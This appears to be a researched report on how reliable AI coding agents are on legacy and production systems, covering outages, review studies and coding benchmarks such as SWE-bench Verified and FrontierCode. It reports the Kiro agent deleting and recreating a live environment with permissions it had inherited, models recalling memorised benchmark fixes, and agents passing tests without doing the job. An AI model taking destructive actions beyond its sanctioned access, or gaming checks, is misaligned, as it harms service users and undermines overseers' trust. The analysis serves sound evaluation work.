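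For the refund program, a certificate might list the recorded cases that matched, the branches of the old program that no test reached, the planted faults that the tests caught, and who approved each remaining difference. The promotion policy might require both programs to run side by side for a quarter, with only the old one issuing refunds, followed by a gradual switch that can be reversed. Ferenczi and colleagues describe a parallel run as common practice. It would help check timing and load, but a quarter in 2026 would not include any 366-day policies either, so the run would not test how the new program handles them.

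### Who publishes these stories

Companies rarely publish their failed migrations, because customers have little to gain from admitting failure and vendors have even less. Published cases can therefore badly distort the success rate even if every one is accurate. Suppose 100 companies try a migration with agents and 30 succeed. If ten of the successful companies and one of the others publish an account, the success rate among published cases is 91%, when the true rate is 30%.

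Nobody knows how often migrations by agents fail or overrun. For large IT transformations in general, the consultancy BCG reports a high risk of failure, with budgets that sometimes grow to two to four times the original and schedules that approach ten years. BCG earns money from advising on such projects, and most of that experience predates capable agents. Even so, its account is far less optimistic than vendors' case studies. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI*, for example, says "AI changes this" after describing armies of consultants who spent years mapping workflows.

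Selection also affects which parts of a project people write about. All of these accounts concentrate on the migration, which is the impressive part. The longest follow-up is the Bun team's list of regressions, and none of the accounts covers what happened when agents or people kept changing the new code for a year.

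## AI-written changes in production: outages and reverted code

Evidence about AI-written changes in production, the live systems that customers use, comes mainly from outage reports and counts of reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. In Amazon's best-documented outage involving a coding agent, the agent had more access than anyone intended, and nobody has reported a fault in code it wrote. At a software company whose developers doubled their output with AI, reverts did not become a larger share of changes. No bank or government agency appears to have publicly traced an outage to a change that an AI agent wrote, though several had outages in November 2026 that officials or executives linked to AI.

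### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which probably means the servers and settings that the system ran on. A 13-hour interruption followed, according to four people cited in the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

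Amazon replied a day after the story appeared, saying that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of the company's 39 regions. It said that computing, storage and databases kept working and that no customer contacted it about the problem. Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration, and it did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment.

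Amazon disputed the cause. It blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and argued that the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026) adds that Kiro typically needs approval from two people before it deploys a change, but that it had inherited its operator's access. This presumably meant that nobody had to approve the deletion.

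Amazon has a point, since correct access settings would have prevented the outage whatever the agent decided. But the agent made a bad decision. An engineer with the same access could also have deleted the environment, though most would probably have looked for a less drastic fix.

After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production. According to The Decoder, several employees told the Financial Times about an earlier disruption involving one of the company's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and there is too little public information to determine which account is correct.

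### Wrong advice from an old wiki

Amazon's shopping site had several outages within a week in early 2026. Internal documents for a meeting about the outages listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to Fortune (2026), which cites CNBC and the Financial Times.

Amazon says none of these outages involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI" because its systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. This claim is hard to accept entirely, since the bad advice came from the tool.

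Some reports said Amazon had introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI. Amazon denies this and says only that it updated its internal guidance.

This small incident may be the more relevant to legacy systems, where out-of-date documentation is normal. The wiki could have misled a person too, but an engineer who opens an old page may notice its date or a reference to a system that no longer exists. An AI tool's summary can easily omit both.

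### Banks and government in November 2026

On November 16, JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble reaching their accounts, and some payments between Chase and other banks were slow. The bank's spokesman blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system", Bussewitz and Sweet report in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (2026).

Two days later, a different explanation appeared. According to three unnamed people who spoke to the *Washington Sun*, bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA), whose classified network had also gone down, had told members of Congress that rushed security patches were to blame. Stanciuc (2026) summarises their account in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team also linked the outages to botched patches (Forlini, 2026, *A failure of implementation*). The two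 explanations are compatible, because a patch can contain a bug, but JPMorgan's statement did not mention patches.

Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, attributed recent glitches to real-time AI cybersecurity patching, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026). He could have meant patches that AI wrote or patches for flaws that AI found. The second seems more likely to describe most of the work, because the bank had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 hired contractors patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. The reports document AI's role in finding the flaws but don't establish who wrote the patches.

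Microsoft's monthly update patched about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier. In The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), the security executive Yuval Itzchakov says emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without full testing. If that happened at the banks, the outages are evidence of the risk of changing old systems too fast, whether people or AI write the changes.

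AI did not cause the best-documented government outage that month. On November 13, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the US for more than four hours. It ruled out its new AI system, SMART, as the cause the same day (Ryan, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026). The initial investigation pointed to a contractor, L3Harris, that was updating old equipment at a remote site (Berger and Rose, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*, 2026). The FAA then found that a newly installed router had overwhelmed its network. Airlines cancelled nearly 20,000 flights (Richardson, *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*, 2026).

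### Bad code, wide permissions and missing approval

In the Kiro outage, the agent could act directly on a live system. Agents in Legacy-Bench and ScarfBench worked in containers and could damage nothing outside them, so their scores measure only whether the code was right. An agent that writes perfect code can still cause an outage if it deletes the servers. Letting an agent only propose changes for others to check limits the damage it can do, even if its code is mediocre.

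These failures also need different remedies. Narrower permissions would have prevented Kiro from deleting the environment, but a test suite for Cost Explorer's code could have passed in full that day. Permissions would not help with an agent that replaces the rounding routine in a billing program, because editing that program is its job. To catch the error, the company needs a test of the old rounding convention or a reviewer who knows it.

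An approval step could stop either kind of mistake if the approver understands the change. A request to delete a live environment would alarm almost anyone, but few people would be alarmed by a tidier rounding routine that passes its test. Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, described the same weakness in security patching to Forlini: "The person approving the patch sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches."

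Amazon's new peer-review rule should therefore make another deletion less likely. It will probably do less to prevent wrong calculations, the error agents made most often on old software in the benchmarks.

### A survey of 300 engineering leaders

A mid-2026 survey suggests that incidents involving AI are common. The company Undo asked 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies, and 81% said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). The companies develop critical software on complex codebases, so their work resembles that of legacy system owners more than most benchmark tasks do.

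The figure is less alarming than it looks, because a company counts if it had even one linked incident. If a large company had 20 production incidents in six months and each had an 8% chance of being linked to AI, the chance of at least one linked incident would be 81% (1 − 0.92²⁰). The survey also relies on respondents' memories and their own definitions of "linked", and Undo sells debugging tools.

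Another, more useful result is that, according to the leaders, 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their engineers fully understand it. This is also an estimate from managers, but it fits with what researchers found in one company's records.

### A company that ordered its developers to double their output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It draws on the company's code history and its logs of who used the AI tools Cursor and Claude Code.

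Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they first used the tools. They subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. This removes the effects of anything that affected everybody, such as holidays or pressure from the target. For example, if a developer's output rose by 30% after they started using AI, but their coworkers' output rose by 10%, the estimated effect of AI would be 20 percentage points.

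By this method, AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The true effect could be as large as the full doubling, because AI may also have caused some of the increase that everybody shared. The comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

Review could not keep up. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company filled the gap mainly with automated reviewers:

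| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Throughout, human reviewers approved about half of pull requests without commenting. Some of them may have read the code carefully and found nothing to criticise, but they had less time to read it than before.

### Reverts stayed rare

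Reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests, and a developer's own share of reverts did not rise after they started using AI. If weaker review had let many more faults through, developers should have had to undo more changes, so he and his colleagues reasonably see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The share of pull requests that were reverted stayed flat, but the company had three times as many pull requests, so the total number of reverts rose, probably to between two and three times what it had been. Staff had to deal with each one. That extra work is justified if the additional changes were worth making, but the study doesn't measure their value.

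The study counts pull requests that are themselves reverts, not pull requests that were later reverted. This makes little difference for the company as a whole, but it also limits what the study can show about AI-written code. AI-written pull requests were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts, but this doesn't mean that developers had to undo them less often. It mostly means that developers seldom used AI to write a revert, or seldom labelled one as AI-written.

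Developers can also fix a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug-fixing pull requests per developer had grown to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether AI was introducing more bugs or developers finally had time to fix old ones. They found no difference between how often developers followed an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same repository and how often they followed it with a new feature, but they checked only for fixes by the same developer within two weeks.

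The result applies mainly to newer code. In repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44%. In older ones, the estimated increase was 12%, which could be due to chance. The main results don't separate reverts by repository age, so the average could hide a rise in reverts in older code. Even the oldest part of the system, a Ruby core from 2012, is young compared with a bank's COBOL, and the company still employs hundreds of people who work on that core.

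### Studies that found harm

Other studies have looked at the code itself, and several found problems. An earlier study by He and colleagues, which they cite in their later paper, found that open-source projects that adopted Cursor sped up briefly but ended up with more complex code. They also cite work by Popescu and colleagues that found more churn in code from agents, meaning programmers changed it again sooner or more often. In a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, however, developers who extended code written with AI help found it no harder to maintain.

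These results are consistent with the flat share of reverts. Complicated code can work correctly for years, so nobody has a reason to revert it, but it makes each later change a little harder and riskier. The agents in SWE-Milestone had trouble with their own earlier work after far fewer changes than this company made in a month, though nobody reviewed the agents' code.

### Outages without a denominator

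Reports of outages leave out how many changes caused no trouble. Suppose a bank's agents make 8,000 changes in a year and cause four outages, while its programmers make 2,000 changes and cause two. The agents caused one outage per 2,000 changes and the programmers one per 1,000, yet a newspaper could accurately report that AI caused twice as many outages as people did. Even the rates would be misleading if the bank gave its programmers all the risky changes.

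Amazon has not published how many changes Kiro made without incident, so one outage can't show whether the agent is more or less reliable than an engineer. The outage does show that an agent with wide permissions can take down a service, which is reason enough to restrict those permissions.

Attributing an outage to AI-written code also becomes less informative as AI writes more of the code. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests at the company in He and colleagues' study were labeled as AI-written. If that code were as reliable as the rest, about 90% of outages caused by faulty changes would trace back to it. Companies also have reasons to slant their accounts of outages. A company that sells a coding agent would rather blame an engineer, and one that neglected its old systems may prefer to blame AI.

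### Faults that nobody reverts

A count of reverts, like a count of failed tests, includes only the faults that somebody noticed. Suppose 2% of a company's changes are faulty, and it notices and reverts half of those. It reverts 1% of its changes, and 10 faulty changes per thousand remain in the system. If the faulty share doubles to 4% but the company catches only a quarter of the faulty changes, it still reverts 1%, and 30 per thousand remain.

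This probably didn't happen at He and colleagues' company, at least for serious faults. It runs an online platform that other businesses use every day, and they would quickly complain if a page didn't load. The risk is greater in a payroll or pension system, where an error may go unnoticed until reverting the change is no longer practical.

Reverting code also doesn't undo its effects. The savings bank that overpaid about $5 million in interest would still have to recover the money after going back to its old program, yet that fault would count the same as a misplaced button in a tally of reverts.

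## SWE-bench Verified: what a score on clean repositories measures

AI companies have widely used SWE-bench Verified since 2024 to show how well their models fix software. Its 500 tasks are mostly short, well-described bugs in clean, well-tested Python projects. The best models now solve nearly all of them. But OpenAI, which compiled the benchmark, stopped trusting the score in February 2026, and a separate review found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed. The score is an even weaker guide to safety on a legacy system, because it doesn't measure how many of an agent's mistakes the owner would catch.

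### From a fixed bug to a score

Each task begins with a resolved GitHub issue (a bug report or request) from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, but not the programmers' fix or the tests used for scoring.

Some of the tests in SWE-bench Verified fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, so they detect regressions. The agent's code has to pass all of them, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. In one task, the web framework Django queries its database during a login even when no username is given. The original programmers fixed this with two lines that end the login attempt early if the username or password is missing.

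Many tasks in the first SWE-bench, from 2023, were unfair because their descriptions were too vague or their tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

SWE-bench Verified still contains many unfair tasks. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting it. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), which is 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that 5–10% of tasks were flawed.

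In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that the issue didn't specify. One issue is a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show the types of variables in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original programmer chose and that isn't in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

In another 26 tasks, the tests checked functionality that the description left out. For example, one change to the mathematics library SymPy resolved three issues, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

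### Fixes the models had seen

OpenAI's other complaint was that models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, while strict tests lower them. The projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task, for up to 15 turns, to find out what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 recalled the two-line Django fix from the task's number and a few words of the issue. Given only the number of another task, Gemini 3 Flash produced the new rule for valid usernames and the lines where it belonged.

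The two effects don't simply cancel out, because memory helps most where the tests are unfair. One set of tests requires a parameter, `edit_only`, that isn't explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to Django adding such a parameter around version 4.1, so the model included one. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

Later scores also suggest that memory plays a part. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, or about 475 tasks, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. OpenAI's audit found flaws in 82 tasks, so even if the model passed all 418 tasks without a known flaw, it must also have passed at least 57 flawed ones. But some of those may be easier than the engineers thought, and a strong model can sometimes guess what a test requires.

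OpenAI advised other companies to switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the advice after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some have the same faults as before, but others have tests that check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while OpenAI's agent-based review put it at 4.1%. These tests are a bigger concern for the owner of a legacy system than overly strict ones, which make good fixes look bad.

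### Would a maintainer accept the fix?

For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 fixes written by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 of the human fixes that the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers were not told who had written each fix.

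The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so some of their rejections must reflect personal judgement or changed standards. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged. The models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than under automatic grading.

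Maintainers rejected fixes for failing to solve the problem, breaking other code, or poor quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions. Not every rejection is a safety problem, since poor style won't put a wrong amount on a payslip. But METR got similar results when it counted a fix as good enough if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, so minor faults don't explain all the rejections.

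The agents were at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments. METR expects that better instructions and feedback would solve many of the problems. But the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one issue. This can be consistent with OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI checked whether a test could reject a correct fix, while METR checked whether the fixes that failed were correct. A fix can be wrong even when the task's test is unfair. With only 27 issues in the sample, the true share of such issues could also be as high as 19%.

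### FrontierCode and the 49.1% score

Cognition designed its FrontierCode benchmark so that scores reflect maintainers' judgement. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. The grading covers correctness, the quality of the agent's own tests, style, and whether the agent changed more than it should have. A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and other solutions get a weighted score.

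Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and gives more weight to requirements that an agent should work out for itself. For instance, a request may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a parallel part, and a thorough agent would fix both.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in the November results that accompanied Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In Cognition's own October results, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Kimi K3 scored 17.7%, though it had been only about ten points behind Opus 5.5 on the previous version of the benchmark.

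A solution can pass every blocking criterion and still lose marks elsewhere, so a score of 49.1% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the model's changes. The share of solutions that passed every blocking criterion must be at least 49.1% and is probably higher.

FrontierCode's projects are open-source and actively maintained, so most of them are clean repositories too. Yet Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and only 29.3% on an earlier version of FrontierCode, as The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* also reports. Harder tasks and stricter grading can therefore cause a very large drop in scores without any legacy code, so it is hard to attribute low scores on legacy benchmarks to the age of the software.

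### The argument that clean benchmarks overstate safety

The case against relying on these scores has four premises:

1. Work on legacy systems differs from work on clean repositories in ways that matter.
2. Agents do worse on it.
3. Their failures there are harder to detect.
4. Companies rely on scores from clean repositories when they decide where to use agents.

If all four are true, companies will give agents more responsibility for legacy systems than they should. The evidence for them is uneven.

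### How the work differs

The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, and each came with an issue that explained the problem. By contrast, Espinasse and colleagues found that the Sopra Steria payroll programs had a median cyclomatic complexity of about 766 and a maximum of 7,434. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent routes through a program. Testing all those routes in the most complex program would take thousands of tests, and a programmer changing one deduction can't easily tell which routes it affects.

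One advantage of an old system is that it works, so an agent migrating it can check its work against the original. In the Django task, the existing behaviour is the bug, so the agent can't use it as a guide to the right answer.

### Whether agents do worse

In April 2026, models that solved more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified solved at most 42.5% of Legacy-Bench. Specific Labs' newer *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on private code licensed from real businesses. The tasks were like those the businesses' engineers do, such as correcting billing, calculating taxes and migrating customers. Claude Fable 5.1 resolved 38.8% of them.

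That is far below the 95.0% its predecessor scored on SWE-bench Verified, but Real-SWE has only ten tasks. Its 640 scored runs cover eight combinations of model and scaffold, which works out to eight attempts per task for each combination. Repeated attempts make the score on those tasks more precise without making the tasks more representative. Private code also isn't necessarily old or badly documented.

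There is also strong evidence in agents' favor. In October, OpenAI reported a 97.9% success rate on COBOL migrations. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 took one day to make a change throughout a 50-million-line Ruby codebase at Stripe, a payments company, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. The Stripe result comes from the customer's early testing and doesn't include a count of faults found afterwards, but it does show that an agent can work across a large private codebase.

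Agents seem to do well on old software when the existing program determines the right answer and they can compare their output with it, so we can no longer safely assume that they do worse on old software in general. The evidence is much less encouraging for changes to a system whose rules nobody has written down, and most legacy maintenance involves such changes.

### Whether the failures are harder to detect

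There are strong reasons to expect a shortage of tests and reviewers to matter in legacy systems, since wrong amounts in COBOL raise no error, but few studies have measured the effect. METR's review at least suggests how large it could be. Maintainers found many problems that their projects' tests had missed, so even a clean repository depends on people who know the code.

The main objection is that a company can choose how carefully it checks. If it builds a parity harness, as Mistral did for the Fortran simulator, it may catch more faults than an ordinary open-source test suite would. How hard faults are to detect therefore depends partly on what the owner will spend, not just on the age of the code. A company that hands maintenance to an agent to save money may not want to spend much on checking.

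Nobody seems to have measured what share of agents' mistakes the owners of legacy systems catch. A company could estimate it by planting faults and counting how many are caught.

### Who relies on the score

OpenAI writes that coding evaluation results inform its deployment and safety decisions. Model makers also still cite SWE-bench Verified in their announcements. Anthropic reported a score for Claude Fable 5 in June, four months after OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores.

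But deciding to release a model is different from deciding to let it edit a bank's payroll programs. Companies that depend heavily on agents often run their own tests. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes an engineer at Cursor, a maker of coding tools, whose job is to evaluate models on long engineering problems. According to another article in the series, Cognition's head of research has tried nearly every Claude model inside Devin, and Fable 5 was the first he would trust to run overnight. Anthropic published both articles as customer stories. Itaú Unibanco also discovered the column-72 errors by trying agents on its own COBOL.

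OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the benchmark as partly a way to track how well models could act on their own, which OpenAI treated as a risk. Anyone who relied on inflated scores for that purpose would have overestimated the risk.

The premise that organisations rely on scores from clean repositories is therefore the least supported of the four. There is little public evidence of how banks, insurers or government agencies choose agents, and smaller organisations without an evaluation team may well go by published scores. The argument works better as a warning against treating a clean-repository score as a safety rating than as a description of what organisations do.

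### Failures that get past the checks

The warning holds even if agents do just as well on legacy systems. A pass rate measures how often an agent fails, but the errors that stay in a system are the ones nobody detects:

undetected errors = failure rate × share of failures that checks miss

Suppose an agent gets 20% of its changes wrong on a well-tested project, and the checks catch 90% of the faulty ones. That leaves 2% of all changes wrong and undetected. A better agent, working on an insurer's old system, gets only 10% wrong, but the checks there catch just 20% of the faults. That leaves 8%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how an agent can be more capable and its use less safe:

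| Out of 1,000 changes | Well-tested project, weaker agent | Legacy system, better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 200 | 100 |
| Faulty and caught | 180 | 20 |
| Faulty and undetected | 20 | 80 |
| Share of accepted changes that are faulty | 2.4% | 8.2% |

The insurer could get down to 20 undetected faults by finding an agent that fails only 2.5% of the time, or by keeping its current agent and raising detection from 20% to 80%. A higher benchmark score is some evidence of a lower failure rate, but it doesn't measure how many faults the insurer would detect.

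If both agents failed 10% of the time, the well-tested project would have ten undetected faults per 1,000 changes and the insurer would still have 80. Weaker checks are therefore enough to justify caution, even without the disputed premise that agents do worse on legacy code.

A better agent can lower the share of faults that are detected, because the faults it avoids are likely to be the ones that produce an error message. Suppose that, of a weaker agent's 200 faulty changes, 180 crash and 20 silently write a wrong amount. The better agent avoids 100 of the crashes but none of the wrong amounts. The failure rate halves, but the 20 wrong amounts still go undetected, so the share of faults detected falls from 90% to 80%. Similarly, in the COBOLAssist experiment, compiler messages helped GPT-4o get rid of compile errors much faster than wrong results.

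The formula also counts all errors equally, so a company would do better to calculate it separately for errors that cost money or affect someone's benefits.

### Making COBOL worse on purpose

How much weight scores on legacy benchmarks deserve depends on how closely the benchmarks resemble legacy systems. Companies rarely publish their COBOL, so Espinasse and colleagues tried to produce realistic programs by having an agent write clean ones and then degrade them. Their method, Spec2COBOLRot, works like this:

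1. An agent running GPT-5.4 writes a COBOL program and data files from a specification. The pipeline compiles and runs the program and returns any errors to the agent, for up to five rounds.
2. A second agent adds patterns from a library of 26 that the researchers found in Sopra Steria's payroll programs. Fifteen are bad habits, such as tangled GOTO jumps and unused variables. Eight are ordinary COBOL conventions, and three are features that make later migration difficult, such as packed decimal numbers.
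3. Analysis tools measure the program's size, complexity, GOTO statements and other properties. If any of them is outside its target range, the agent adds more patterns. The loop stops when everything is within range or after five rounds.

The researchers chose four size bands and used the 14 real programs to estimate target ranges for the other properties of programs in each band. For example, a program with 20,000 to 25,000 lines should have between 504 and 1,153 GOTO statements.

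The benchmark's makers started with clean programs so that an expert could check each one against its specification. If degrading a program doesn't change what it does, they have a realistic program whose business rules they still know. They can then ask an agent to recover those rules or migrate the program, and grade the result with some confidence.

But degrading a program often changed what it did. Espinasse and colleagues ran the process three times on each of three programs, which handled bank transactions, payroll and insurance. At the smallest size, only five of the nine runs left the program's output unchanged. In the other four, every output file changed, even though the degraded programs still compiled and ran.

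The experiment is a small test of maintenance, since programmers often have to reorganise code without changing its results. The loop made the agent's job harder than necessary by checking the program's structure after each round but not its output. Espinasse and colleagues think checking the output each time would probably have been better. They also used a limited set of synthetic data, so the five apparently successful runs could contain differences that none of these inputs revealed.

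If degrading the code also changed what the program does, a benchmark could penalize correct answers. Suppose the specification requires a 5% discount, but the degraded program no longer applies it. An agent that correctly reports what the program does would lose marks because its answer doesn't match the specification.

### How realistic the programs were

The degraded programs fell within the target ranges on nearly every measure. Two people with long experience of legacy systems read them and were impressed by the COBOL, but found it "arguably too clean" for real industrial code.

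The programs had no copybooks, for example, though real systems are full of them. They also closed every IF statement with END-IF. Many old programs rely on a full stop instead, and a misplaced full stop changes which lines the condition controls. An agent could do well on the generated programs without handling either problem.

The largest programs also lacked the variety of real code, because the agent tended to reach the required size by adding near-copies of the same paragraphs. The programs had the right measurements, so a person still had to read them to notice the repetition. Agents do something similar when they make a test pass without doing the job.

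The experts did recognise one payroll calculation as typical of old code. It works out an hourly rate, stores it with two decimal places, and uses the stored rate to calculate overtime at 1.25 times normal pay. COBOL drops the extra decimals unless the program specifies rounding. If someone earns $3,100 for 160 hours, the rate is $19.375, but the program stores $19.37. For 20 hours of overtime it pays $484.25, while a new program that kept the full rate would pay $484.37. A migration benchmark needs details like this because an agent could easily "correct" the rate and change people's pay.

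Programs that are cleaner than real ones probably make agents look better than they would on a company's own system. Generated programs could also make agents look worse, because they can be more complicated than their business rules justify, whereas complications in a real program often have a reason that an experienced programmer could work out.

Licensing real code, as Specific Labs did, avoids these problems, but the code has to stay private, so outsiders can't examine the tasks. As an alternative for future work, Espinasse and colleagues suggest writing a maintenance plan that covers several decades and having an agent carry out the patches one at a time, so that the program becomes complicated in roughly the way real programs do.
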